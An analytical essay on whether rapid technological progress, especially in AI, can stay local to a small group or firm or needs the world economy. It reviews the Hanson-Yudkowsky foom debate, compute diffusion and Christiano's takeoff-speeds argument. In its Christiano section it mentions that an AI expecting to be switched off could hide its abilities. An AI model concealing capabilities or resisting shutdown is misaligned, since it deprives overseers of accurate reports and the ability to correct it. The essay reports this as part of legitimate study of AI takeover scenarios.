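# Whether rapid technological progress can happen in a garage or a single firm, and how computing capacity has spread across the world

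## What the dispute is about and the terms it needs

People who forecast technology disagree about how much of the world has to take part for a technology to advance quickly. Some picture a small team whose first invention helps it make the next, and so on, until within months nobody else can catch up. Others picture an economy in which every workshop and laboratory depends on tools, parts and knowledge from thousands of others, so none can get far ahead of the rest. Progress in such an economy could still be very fast, but it would happen in most places at once. Most of the recent argument concerns artificial intelligence (AI), though the same question comes up for engines, aircraft and chips.

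The modern dispute goes back to *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999, revised 2001), in which the economist Robin Hanson argued that futurists expect far more autarky (making what one needs without trade) than a world of specialists is likely to have. In late 2008 he debated the point on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thought that a single AI system might improve its own software and leave everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts; "foom" is their slang for a sudden runaway gain in capability. Yudkowsky remarked there that most of his critics objected to "fast", by which he meant weeks or hours, whereas Hanson objected to "local". Someone can expect AI to transform the world within a few years and still doubt that any one group will do it alone.

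### Three scales and three questions

Hanson's descriptions of the view he opposes differ a good deal on how small the small group is. In the essay, it was a small country or a large corporation. In 2008 he made up a company called UberTool, which would spend millions on tools for making better tools, keep the main improvements to itself, and emerge only when it could undercut most industries. Later, in a passage from his book *Age of Em* quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), the group was one AI system and a small supporting team, with resources "tiny on a global scale".

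The dispute can be described with three sizes of group. A *garage* is a handful of people with consumer equipment and little money, whatever building they work in. A *single firm* may have many thousands of times as much money, and it can hire specialists, fill warehouses with machines and bind its staff to secrecy. The *world economy* is everyone, buying from and copying one another, with nobody in charge. Evidence about one size does not automatically apply to another. Even if hobbyists cannot build a leading AI model, a company with billions of dollars' worth of computers might still pull away from its rivals.

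For any given invention there are then three things to find out:

- **Origin:** where did the decisive idea arise?
- **Inputs:** where did the tools, parts and earlier knowledge come from?
- **Lead:** how long did others take to catch up?

The answers can support different sides of the dispute. Suppose two friends in a rented garage find a way to train a speech-recognition program with a tenth of the usual computing. They use a gaming computer whose main chip was designed by one company and manufactured by another on a different continent. Most of their software was written by strangers who gave it away, and they started from a method in a published paper. Eleven months after they begin selling the program, four competitors offer something just as good, one of them because it hired a former flatmate who had watched the work. The advance originated in a garage, but its inputs came from all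 over the world and its lead lasted less than a year. It would be accurate to say both that two amateurs beat an industry and that they needed the industry to do it.

Conversely, a manufacturer could buy nearly all its ideas and parts from outside, yet stay ahead for fifteen years because no rival can match its factory.

*Local progress*, which Yudkowsky expected and Hanson doubted, requires a gain in capability to arise in one small group or firm and stay there long enough to put that group far ahead of everyone else. The two friends meet the first condition but not the second. *Global progress* is the alternative, in which each part of the world advances by using what the other parts have made and learned. Local progress is still possible for a group that buys its inputs, but it is fragile, because a supplier can stop selling to the group and will usually sell to its rivals too.

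The 2008 exchange was less heated on the question of what makes a lead long or short. Hanson listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. Leaks narrow it because others copy the best design. Interdependence also narrows it, because a winner that needs inputs from other firms passes part of its gains to them. The gap widens if earlier wins help a competitor win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added some of his own, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He focused mostly on that one and on the accumulation of earlier wins. The two men had roughly the same list but disagreed about how much each factor matters, which gives some hope that evidence could narrow the dispute.

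Distinguishing invention, production and diffusion also removes some needless disagreement. *Invention* is getting a thing to work for the first time. *Production* is making it reliably, in quantity, at a price people will pay. *Diffusion* is its spread from the first users to other people, firms and countries, which is what ends an early lead. Garages have their best chance at invention. Production usually takes more people and equipment. Software is a partial exception because copying a program costs almost nothing, but running it for a million customers can take many machines.

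### The vocabulary of AI

*Compute* is computing capacity. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. They rate a machine by its operations per second and a job by the total it needs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives GPT-4, the language model that the American company OpenAI released in 2023, as the first model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A desktop machine that managed a hundred trillion operations a second would need about 3,000 years for that. Some important AI systems need far less. By the same paper's figures, AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, or twelve days on the same desktop machine. Even so, AlphaFold was developed at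 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rather than in a garage, so the job evidently required more than cheap computing.

*Training* produces a model. A program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model does well on a large body of data. *Running* a model, which engineers call "inference", means using the finished parameters to answer a question or carry out a task. The developer pays for training before anyone can use the model, whereas running it adds a small cost with each use.

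The *frontier* is the set of the most capable systems at a given date. It moves, so a group that matches last year's frontier has not caught up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, tracks the frontier with an index that combines many tests, and finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

A few people with a good desktop computer can run an AI model close to what was recently the best in the world, though they could not have trained it. In 2025 Epoch AI found that one top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

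They can use it because some developers publish *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Closed models stay on the developer's machines, and customers send requests over the internet. Pilz and colleagues stress that a developer that publishes its parameters gives up control permanently, because nobody can recall the copies.

The gap between open and closed models is a rough measure of how long a lead lasts in AI, and its size depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, since January 2026. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months rather than four, so the frontier has probably been moving in jumps or faster than its average. *How far behind are open models*,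 an analysis of 17 tests, puts the lag at roughly 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. The private tests seem the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Neither method measures a lead that a company holds with a model it has not yet released.

*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that gives the same AI performance for less compute. Research reviewed by Pilz and colleagues found that better methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022. *The Price of Progress* (2025) examines the cost of running models rather than training them, and found that the price of a given test score fell by a factor of five to ten per year for frontier models. The study then looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition on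 prices, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about threefold a year.

An improved method is in principle easy to copy because nothing has to be shipped, but others have to learn about it first. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Methods that companies keep secret still spread through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs.

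### Why it matters who has computers

An idea about AI is of little use to someone with no machine to try it on, so the spread of computers bears on all three questions. When more people have machines, a breakthrough is more likely to start in a garage, but a long lead is less likely because more rivals could reproduce the breakthrough once they know it is possible. If a few firms hold most of the compute, breakthroughs that need a lot of it will start in those firms, and outsiders will take longer to follow.

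Pilz and colleagues built a simple model of how this works as computing gets cheaper. Write *i* for the dollars that a group spends on training. Hardware turns dollars into operations, *h*(*i*), and algorithms turn operations into performance, so that performance is

*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)).

As *h* and *a* improve, a given performance costs less every year, so more groups can reach it (the *access effect*). Any given budget, from the smallest to the largest, also buys more performance every year (the *performance effect*).

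The cost of training a program to recognise images in a standard collection with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a drop of at least 200-fold. Two separate trends roughly account for this. Better methods halve the compute needed every nine months, and hardware doubles its operations per dollar about every two years, which together would cut the cost about 160-fold in four years. Language models may well not follow the same rates, but if they did, the $100 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost would fall to $5,000 in a little under eight years. Someone in a garage would have to wait about that long to train such a model from scratch, but could download one within a year.

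Pilz and colleagues trace how a new ability spreads as costs fall. The biggest spender reaches it first, then a middling company, and eventually an individual. By then, the biggest spender has moved on to something better. It is therefore easy to confuse a lead in a particular ability, which runs out, with a lead at the frontier, which may last as long as the difference in budgets does.

That conclusion depends on assumptions that the same paper later relaxes. Its basic version assumes that every group spends a constant amount and benefits equally from better methods. But AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest spenders, and those companies keep their best methods secret. Both facts lengthen the lead. A ceiling on useful performance shortens it. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s,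 so even a large budget no longer gives much of an advantage there. Published weights also shorten the lead, because people who download a model don't have to pay to train it.

For the same reason, a count of computers is only part of the evidence. The number of people who own a computer affects where an idea could start and how many others could try it out. The share of total capacity held by the largest owners affects who can turn the idea into a frontier system. Both numbers can rise together. For example, a country could have ten times as many computer owners as a generation ago and also have a larger fraction of its compute inside five companies.

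## The argument that progress needs the whole world economy

The case against local progress starts from the fact that even a group with plenty of computers bought them from somebody else. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson argued that nearly everything people make depends on the work of strangers, and that this dependence made people rich.

### Why specialisation pays

Self-sufficiency came before specialisation. A living cell makes most of what it needs, and a human body needs little beyond food, water, air and some warmth. Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that supplied nearly all their own wants. Then towns began to specialise, and later whole regions did. Now the parts of an ordinary product may cross several oceans before anyone buys it. Hanson thought the gains from specialising far outweighed the cost of shipping, because specialists who work near one another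 become much better at improving what they make. The dispute depends on this last point. If specialisation only made goods cheaper, a small group could accept a few years of poverty and still invent quickly, but Hanson claimed that invention itself slows down without specialisation.

The popular form of the argument is *I, Pencil*, a 1958 essay by Leonard Read, who ran an American foundation that promoted free markets. The narrator is a pencil, which traces its origins to cedar from California and Oregon, graphite from Ceylon, and an eraser made partly from the oil of seeds grown in the Dutch East Indies, as well as the saws, ships and rope needed to supply them, and even the loggers' coffee. Read concluded that no single person knows how to make a pencil. His example is good evidence that production depends on inputs from around the world, but weaker evidence that invention does, since inventing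 a better pencil may not need the whole world's help. In 1795, when war had cut France off from English graphite, Nicolas-Jacques Conté worked out how to bake powdered graphite with clay, a method pencil makers still use.

A colony in space illustrates how expensive complete self-sufficiency would be. Shalizi (2021), in *Import Substitution Is a Harsh Mistress*, considered a colony that could carry on if the Earth became uninhabitable, and so could import nothing, not even spare parts. It would need a whole industrial economy in miniature. It would also have to redesign most of its machinery, because engineers on Earth assume normal gravity, free air, cheap water and somewhere large to dump waste heat. The design work is a fixed cost, and the colony would have few people to share it. If a new pump cost $10 million to design, each buyer's share would be $1 with ten million buyers, but $10,000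 with a thousand.

Shalizi also argues that technology would improve slowly in a tiny market. Such a market can support perhaps one producer in each industry, so nobody tries a rival approach or fears a competitor. A firm on Earth that stopped trading would have air and gravity, but it would face the same difficulty.

### What a breakaway technology would have to be like

Hanson used this argument against six visions of the future that were popular among his friends: space colonies, all-purpose miniature factories, human-level AI, anonymous digital credentials, private law, and what he called a "local singularity", in which one small group suddenly outgrows the world. He thought each vision assumed that some part of society would need remarkably little from the rest. He guessed that people make this error because their minds evolved in small self-sufficient tribes, so a small self-sufficient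 unit feels natural.

Nanotechnology, the control of matter at the scale of atoms, was expected to make manufacturing equipment very cheap. By Hanson's figures, such equipment accounted for about 5% of GDP, and manufacturing as a whole for about 15%. To make all of manufacturing cheap, somebody would also have to automate quality control, waste handling and error correction, and fit everything into one machine. People who imagined a household box that could make anything had assumed, without noticing, this much larger achievement as well.

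A local singularity requires a technology that meets two conditions. Progress in it must depend only on advances in that same technology, which a few researchers can keep producing at will, and great progress in it must be enough to overpower everyone else. Pure mathematics comes fairly close to the first condition, since a mathematician can do a lot with a desk and a library, but mathematics alone has never been enough to conquer a country. Computer chips are militarily important, but making them requires materials and machines from many other industries. Hanson wrote in 2001 that the world had not yet seen a technology that met both conditions.

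The story about tribal minds adds little to this argument, because people may be biased towards expecting self-sufficiency and still be right about a particular case. Hanson also conceded that none of his six visions was physically impossible, and said the real question was whether people would find the benefits worth the costs. That seems a fair test for space colonies, because a colony needs many willing settlers. It is a weaker test for a local singularity, which would need only one group that thought it worthwhile.

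One of his forecasts has since failed. He expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single program with broad common sense. Instead, companies built large language models, each of which can converse, translate, write programs and answer questions on most subjects. These models are more self-sufficient than earlier software in that they need less specialised help for each task, but the companies that train them still depend on chips from a worldwide supply chain and text that millions of other people wrote.

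### The personal computer as a misleading example

In "Whither Manufacturing?", a post of 2 December 2008 that he and Yudkowsky reprinted in their book, Hanson wrote that "there is no general law of increasingly local production". He thought people had learned too much from the personal computer. Computers once filled rooms and now fit in pockets, which encourages the belief that everything else will also shrink and move into the home. Hanson added in passing that computing itself was becoming less local.

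His reason was that large plants have advantages and drawbacks, and the balance differs between industries. In plants that process bulk materials, output grows roughly with the volume of the vessels, while the cost of the equipment grows roughly with their surface. A tank twice as large in every dimension holds eight times as much but needs only four times as much wall, so the equipment cost per unit of output halves. But small plants near the customer deliver sooner and offer more variety. Politics can also favor either size, because owners of small plants can avoid regulation more easily, while owners of large ones can win subsidies more easily.

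The Seasteading Institute, which promotes permanent settlements at sea, quoted the passage against some of its own supporters, who assumed that technology would keep making it easier for a family to produce its own power, water and food. The institute's writer wanted that to be true, since such a family could sail away from any government, but thought that sailboat-scale equipment was still vastly inefficient. Some readers disagreed. One said that in the last years of the Soviet Union, Leningrad stopped purifying all its tap water to drinking standard, and residents fitted small purifiers to their taps. He considered this an improvement, because nobody needs drinking water to wash a floor. The example is reasonable, but the residents presumably bought their purifiers from a factory, so it shows local use of a machine spreading without local manufacture.

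### Growing together, at changing speeds

Hanson's main example of how technologies depend on one another was the computer chip. Designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, so each generation takes more engineers and money. Chips have kept improving because the world has grown richer and can spend more on developing them. Part of that wealth comes from farming, shipping, medicine and other industries outside chipmaking. On this view, a chip company that could draw only on its own earlier earnings would make slower progress.

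Hanson related the argument to very long-run growth. By his estimates, the world economy took about 200,000 years to double before farming, about 1,000 years between the start of farming and the industrial revolution, and about 15 years over the last century. The last two doubling times correspond to annual growth of roughly 0.07% and 4.7%. In *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions*, Hanson (2006) noted that each change of pace took less time than one doubling at the old pace, so the next should take less than 15 years. He suggested intelligent machines as a possible cause and warned that wages might fall rapidly.

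The change to farming shortened the economy's doubling time about 200-fold, and the change to industry shortened it about 67-fold. Another change of similar size would cut it from fifteen years to between four and twelve weeks. Hanson expected the whole economy to share in any such change.

The evidence for the speed is weak, since two changes of pace are a small sample and the earliest doubling times are rough reconstructions. The evidence for growing *together* is even weaker, since farming spread over thousands of years and the first industrial countries gained a long lead over the rest. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson himself said that farmers had displaced hunters. But he thought winners' advantages had been much smaller after the rise of farming and industry than after the origin of life, when one form of life seems to have removed every trace of its competitors. He attributed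 the smaller advantages mainly to information leaking more easily. His argument is about relative size, so it is compatible with a lead that is very large by ordinary standards.

### The cost of isolation in a formula

Economists have a way of making the argument precise. The research production function, which Charles Jones introduced in the 1990s in close to its present form, relates the growth of technology to the number of people doing research and to what they already know:

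growth rate of A = θ L^λ A^(φ−1)

- **A** is the level of technology, for instance how much one worker can produce with given equipment.
- **L** is the amount of research effort, usually the number of researchers.
- **θ** (theta) is a constant for how productive research is in general.
- **λ** (lambda) describes what happens when more people do research at the same time. If it equals 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.
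- **φ** (phi) describes how existing technology affects the next step. If it is below 1, each further 1% of improvement takes more research than the one before.

Hanson's chip example is the case with φ below 1. As A rises, the last term of the formula shrinks and pulls growth down, and only a rising L can hold growth steady. For the two to balance, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^(1−φ). Technology then grows *r* times as fast as research effort, where

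r = λ/(1−φ).

The quantity *r* is the returns to research: how many times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

If a region with 1% of the world's researchers stopped exchanging goods and ideas with the rest of the world, but its research staff grew at the same percentage rate as everyone else's, its technology would also grow at the same rate in the long run. This is because growth depends on how quickly the staff expands rather than how large it is. But the *level* of technology is proportional to L^r, where L is the size of the research staff, so the region's technology would settle at 0.01^r of the world's level. That is 10% if r = 0.5, 1% if r = 1, and 0.01% if r = 2.

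The isolated region reaches today's world level of technology when its research staff has grown a hundredfold, to the size of the world's today. At 4% growth a year, that takes about 117 years. The delay doesn't depend on *r*, because a higher *r* widens the technology gap but speeds up technological growth in the same proportion.

A group that left the world economy tomorrow would start out better off than this, since it would take existing knowledge with it. Its growth rate would still drop at once to 0.01^λ of the world's. If λ = 1, a field that had been doubling every year worldwide would at first advance at a rate of one doubling per century within the group. If λ = 0.5, the rate would be one doubling per decade. The group's technology would seem modern for a while and then fall steadily further behind.

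Hanson wrote that smaller isolated regions grew more slowly in the past, but under the formula they end up poorer while growing just as fast. His version holds if φ is exactly 1, because the growth rate then permanently depends on the number of researchers. It can also hold if better technology lets a region feed more people and so have more inventors, as was largely the case before industrialization. Economists test these possibilities with data on population size and on the rising amount of research needed to produce new ideas, but Hanson's essay offered no such data.

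The formula also leaves "researcher" undefined. In the past, counting people was enough, but a program that could do research by itself would belong in L as well. A company with 1% of the world's scientists might then have a much larger share of the world's research effort if it also had a large share of the computers. Such a company would lose less from isolation than the example suggests. This is probably the most important way AI could differ from the technologies Hanson had in mind.

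### Fifteen reasons from *The Age of Em*

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is mostly about an imagined economy of "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. A passage that Muehlhauser quoted from it lists fifteen reasons to doubt that one AI system and its small team could outgrow the world within days or months. Hanson thought this scenario resembled the plot of a super-villain comic book. Several of his reasons respond to the scenario's supporters, who point out that humans can do many different mental tasks, that they beat the other primates, that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and that people make systematic errors of reasoning. The supporters think a designer who understood all this might find one big improvement that helps with every kind of mental task.

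Three of the fifteen depend on the state of AI research in 2016. Hanson wrote that a system's overall design, or architecture, had made only a modest difference to performance in sixty years, that proposals for new architectures were becoming rarer, and that better algorithms seemed to follow from better hardware. Soon after he made the remark about rarity, in 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, an architecture that almost every large language model now uses.

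His other two claims about AI research have some support. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the performance of transformers depended strongly on the amount of computing, data and parameters and only weakly on the models' shape. But in Pilz and colleagues' figures for image recognition, algorithms improved faster than hardware. Better hardware may still have allowed researchers to find and test those algorithms.

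The transformer is some evidence for both sides. Researchers at Google produced a design that changed the whole field, as the believers in big insights would expect. But Google published the design, and its competitors were soon building on it. If Google had kept it secret, the company's lead might have lasted longer. The leading companies are now much more secretive about their methods, so this group of reasons is weaker than it was in 2016.

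Five more of Hanson's points support the view that **minds consist of a great mass of detail**. He argued that brains are like cities or ecosystems, where capable parts matter more than the overall plan. Many separate modules contribute to each mental task, which would explain why people who score well on one test tend to score well on others, even without a single master ability. Humans are bad at most mental tasks that their ancestors had no use for. Many apparent biases are useful adaptations to a complicated social life, and he expected very smart AI to have biases too.

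In a 2010 post that he and Yudkowsky included in their book, Hanson imagined planners who discover a deep theory of cities. They use it to build a city so attractive that people pay trillions to live there, and they spend the profits on better theories until they can rule everyone. He pointed out that nobody worries about this because a good city depends on getting thousands of details right. He thought useful computer tools likewise need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. That was his explanation for why Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the mouse in 1968 and used its own tools to make better ones, never became radically productive.

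Language models have partly confirmed this picture. The knowledge in them is spread over billions of parameters, and no engineer can write it down as a short theory. But no large community had to enter the details by hand. One company can extract them from a huge collection of text with a fairly simple training procedure. The comparison with cities leaves out the possibility that inputs from all over the world can be assembled in one place.

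Three more reasons concern **how humans overtook other primates**. Hanson wrote that human and primate brains differ only modestly, and that the difference at first brought faster innovation rather than better performance. He thought humans won mainly by sharing culture, and that a small change in the brain might have been enough to start this. These reasons don't depend on the state of AI, and nothing in AI since 2016 settles whether they are correct. If he is right, even a lead this large came from many minds copying one another. Yudkowsky reads the same history as a sign that small changes to a mind can have enormous effects.

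The last four are claims about **the economics of research**. Hanson held that:

- society underfunds research, but not vastly;
- most economic progress does not come from basic research;
- most research progress does not come from a few geniuses;
- intelligence is not vastly more useful in research than in other work.

These four points have held up best because they describe the whole economy, so one new technology can't easily overturn them. That breadth also makes them less decisive than they look, since all four could be true of the economy without being true of AI research in particular.

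The passage is extremely compressed. One reader of Muehlhauser's page complained that the works Hanson cited made a much weaker case than his flat assertions implied, and Muehlhauser agreed. J. Storrs Hall, an author who also doubted that a self-improving AI would suddenly take off, commented too. He expected that AI would start to work, people would notice, and money and talent would pour in, as they had into aviation once the Wright brothers showed their machine in Paris. The results would then attract more money, which would produce further results. This is also a feedback loop, but it runs through an entire industry rather than a single laboratory, and Hall thought in 2016 that it had already begun.

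### Firms that trade

The argument so far shows that isolation slows progress, but hardly any serious candidate for local progress is isolated. A large technology company buys chips from abroad, hires graduates of foreign universities, runs free software and can read any published paper. It therefore still benefits from the work of researchers elsewhere, whereas the formula assumes that a region with 1% of the world's researchers has no access to the other 99%.

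When Hanson reposted parts of his essay in 2008, a reader objected that the danger was companies such as Google, which take from the rest of the world without giving back everything they build, and so develop private tools that improve one another. This costs them only the money they could have earned by selling those tools, and a rich company can afford to lose that a little at a time. Hanson had written that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but that small groups with outside connections remained far ahead of them. The reader could accept all of this, because a company that takes in knowledge and lets little out is one of the connected groups.

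Hanson would have to answer that knowledge and profit also flow outwards, through the leaks and interdependence in his list of competitive factors. He thought shared standards, which are also on the list he and Yudkowsky reprinted, make leaks more damaging to the leader. An engineer who moves between companies with similar chips, programming languages and file formats can use what she remembers almost immediately, but the same information is worth much less if the companies' systems have little in common.

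This answer is plausible for most industries, but it assumes that advances leak quickly and that gains are shared, and the benefits of specialisation guarantee neither. A supplier with many competitors may not be able to charge the winner more. Hanson accepted that a group could gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough needed for brain emulation when running an emulation already cost far less than a human wage. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the same book, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-written AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

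The two men agreed more about how trade affects a small innovator. Yudkowsky pointed out that a company which creates only 1% of the progress it uses gains very little by improving its own methods, because a 50% improvement in its own work adds 0.5% to its overall pace. Suppose the best systems in some field double in performance every year. The company makes its researchers 50% more productive and keeps the extra results secret, while its ordinary results still reach everybody. It now manages 1.005 doublings a year and would need 200 years to get one doubling ahead of its rivals.

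The result depends heavily on the company's share of the work. If the company creates half of the progress it uses, the same improvement gives it 1.25 doublings a year, and it is one doubling ahead after four years. If it creates all of the progress it uses, it gains that lead in two years. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest against a garage, which contributes a tiny fraction of what it uses, and gets weaker as a single firm does a larger share of the research in its own field.

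## The argument that a small group can break away

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to create nearly all the progress it used. He explained why in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", a post of 3 December 2008 reprinted in his book with Hanson. Firms in most industries buy one another's parts and hire one another's engineers. But Yudkowsky thought AI programs would be able to trade very little, so whatever one learned would stay inside it and help it learn more.

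### Why improvements might stay in one place

The argument starts from how people wrote AI programs at the time. The author of a chess program could download a database of old games, but could not buy ready-made chess understanding and add it to the program. Every project had its own design, and nearly all the knowledge in its program came from the project's own work.

Yudkowsky thought it would be difficult for AIs to trade ideas even if they had the same design. Suppose two identical AIs see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it. Their internal records no longer match, so neither can copy the other's ideas directly into its own memory. They would first have to match up their concepts, starting with the apple, until they had a common language. This would be much harder for AIs with different designs. Cheap computing also makes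 the effort less worthwhile, since each AI could learn separately from the raw data.

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to program code. An AI that finds a better way to organise its own memory can make the change at once. Passing the change to an AI with a different design requires someone who understands both designs well enough to translate it. A program that could do this would have to understand how AI works, and he thought it would already have started to improve itself rapidly. So one AI would probably be far ahead by the time AIs could easily trade improvements.

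That explains why gains might stay local, but not why they would be large. To explain their size, he relied on recursion, by which he meant a new loop that connects the end of a chain of design work to its beginning. People design computers, but if computers could do the designing, each better computer would speed up work on the next. He thought it absurd to suppose that chips would have improved on the same schedule over the previous fifty years if the researchers themselves had been running on the latest chips.

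Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where *k* is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. At *k* = 1.0006, output doubles after about 1,155 rounds of fission, which Yudkowsky noted can happen in a tenth of a second because each round is so short. If each round of self-improvement made an AI 0.06% more capable, its capability would double in a little over three years at one round a day, or in 48 days at one round an hour.

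This assumes that the gain per round stays the same. Hanson objected that people make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. He also distrusted Yudkowsky's reasoning that an AI would improve either much more slowly or much faster than human researchers, since nothing ties computers to a human pace. Hanson compared this to a start-up that concludes it is a good investment because about half of all conceivable sales forecasts lead to billions in profit. Very few real companies grow like that. Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google did, even though many foolish business plans had promised the same.

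Another reason Yudkowsky expected one AI to do everything was that he thought any single human skill, such as biological research, depends on many mental parts that also support other skills. An AI good enough to replace a biologist would therefore be able to learn many other jobs. He found Hanson's population of specialised AIs, each buying knowledge from the rest, as odd as an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. The general-purpose language models that followed are evidence for his view.

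### The basement and the trading floor

In 2011 the two men debated in person at Jane Street, a trading firm. Yudkowsky summed up his view with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team combines some deep new insights of its own with ones that other scientists have published, then works in private until its program is clever enough to reprogram itself.

He guessed that about ten insights were still missing, each roughly as important as Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect. He was sure the number was neither one nor a thousand, and thought it was probably not a hundred. He admitted this was mostly intuition, based on reading an encyclopedia of cognitive science and judging what it left out.

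Even the team in this basement uses outside work, because it reads published research. Yudkowsky claimed that published research would be enough, and that a project that used it and wrote the rest of its code itself would not suffer like a country that had stopped trading. He compared AI projects to species, which share genes only among their own members.

Hanson accepted that Yudkowsky might be right and was glad that somebody was working on the possibility. But he pointed out that self-improvement at an ordinary, steady rate gives a team no great advantage, because other teams can do it too. To break away, a team would need an insight that let its program improve enormously faster than everyone else's. His nearest real example was Eurisko, Doug Lenat's self-modifying program. Its growth slowed and then stopped, and Lenat decided that it had too little knowledge to go further.

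They also disagreed about secrets. Hanson said that a software company that moves to Silicon Valley accepts that its employees will take secrets to other companies, because other companies' employees will bring secrets to it. Yudkowsky considered this a weaker form of publication rather than trade, and could not think of any group of leading firms that shared all their innovations with one another but hid them from outsiders. When an audience member asked whether the team in the basement would release nothing until it had finished, Yudkowsky joked that they were not planning to put in any windows. He said, to laughter, that his institute would keep its most important insights private and hope that everyone else published theirs.

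The strategy in the joke can work for a small group, provided that most others don't adopt it and that the group's private insights are worth more than the published ones it gets without giving anything up. Hanson's history of innovation gives some reason to doubt the second condition, but neither man had a way to measure the relative value of the two kinds of insight.

### What became of the premise

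The claim that AIs could not trade what they had learned has not held up well. Hanson had replied that new technologies usually begin with a jumble of designs and then settle on a few, which makes sharing easier. AI has since settled mostly on the transformer. A developer who wants a model for legal work will often start with an open-weight model and train it a little more, which engineers call *fine-tuning*. A developer can also train a model on another model's answers, even if the two have different designs and the other model's weights are secret.

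Yudkowsky was partly right about the apple. Engineers can combine two models by averaging their weights if both began as copies of the same model, but this usually fails for models that different teams trained separately. The builders of the largest models still train mostly from scratch. But a competitor usually needs only similar results, which it can often get from published weights or from the other model's answers, without copying that model's internal concepts. Secrecy and cost now protect a lead more than incompatible designs do.

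He also underestimated how much computing AI would need. In 2008 he guessed that a desktop computer from that year, or perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a person. The systems that have come closest needed huge clusters of machines. His 2008 post did allow that researchers might bring an AI to average human ability by using a great deal of hardware, with little help from the AI itself. He thought this less likely and wrote that it would count somewhat against him.

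In 2021 Yudkowsky said that deep learning, the use of large layered networks of adjustable numbers, had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the picture he had argued for to Hanson. He took this as a sign that events can be more extreme than the claims he feels sure of. That is a reasonable point about speed, but the same history is poor support for the idea that a small group can break away, because the fast progress came from an industry whose members used similar methods, hired one another's staff and bought the same chips.

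### Christiano's objection

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection, which doesn't require AIs to trade anything. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. If many people are trying, they will also have built a version slightly worse than that one, and so on. The worse versions would already be extremely useful. The first superhuman AI would therefore appear in a world that nearly superhuman AI had already changed, and its owner's competitors would not be far behind.

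*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, follows the argument between the two men that ended in a long online exchange in 2021. Christiano forecast that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now grows 2.8% a year and doubles in about 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" version would be far faster than any growth on record. He gave the fast alternative about a one-in-three chance.

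Yudkowsky thought that smooth progress could still look sudden from outside. The essay illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. A minor journal reports a better test score when its IQ goes from 5 to 15, but all of society changes when it goes from 66 to 200, even though the rate is the same. Regulators might also keep useful AI out of the economy, so that output would not rise much beforehand. An AI that expected people to switch it off could also hide its abilities.

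He also denied that every invention has a worse version that is still useful. For example, a country either has a nuclear bomb or it doesn't, and nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

His main example was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second led to language, mathematics and spacecraft. The second increase took about 7 million years, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 would be about a year.

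Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering. He compared evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department. Its sales jump when it finally hires salespeople, but only because it had neglected something so obvious. He argued that AI companies are trying to make their products useful, so they should find any easy tenfold improvement early. Yudkowsky conceded that progress would look at least somewhat different when people aim for general ability, but not that it would be smooth. He argued that human brains had evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting other humans, yet turned out to be able to build nuclear power stations.

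Christiano's argument seems stronger. The comparison with chimpanzees is a single case, and evolution wasn't aiming at the result. But his own argument depends on how many people are looking for improvements. It is convincing for an approach on which companies spend billions, because any large gain would pay for itself, but less so for an approach that most researchers have abandoned, where a big improvement could go unnoticed for years.

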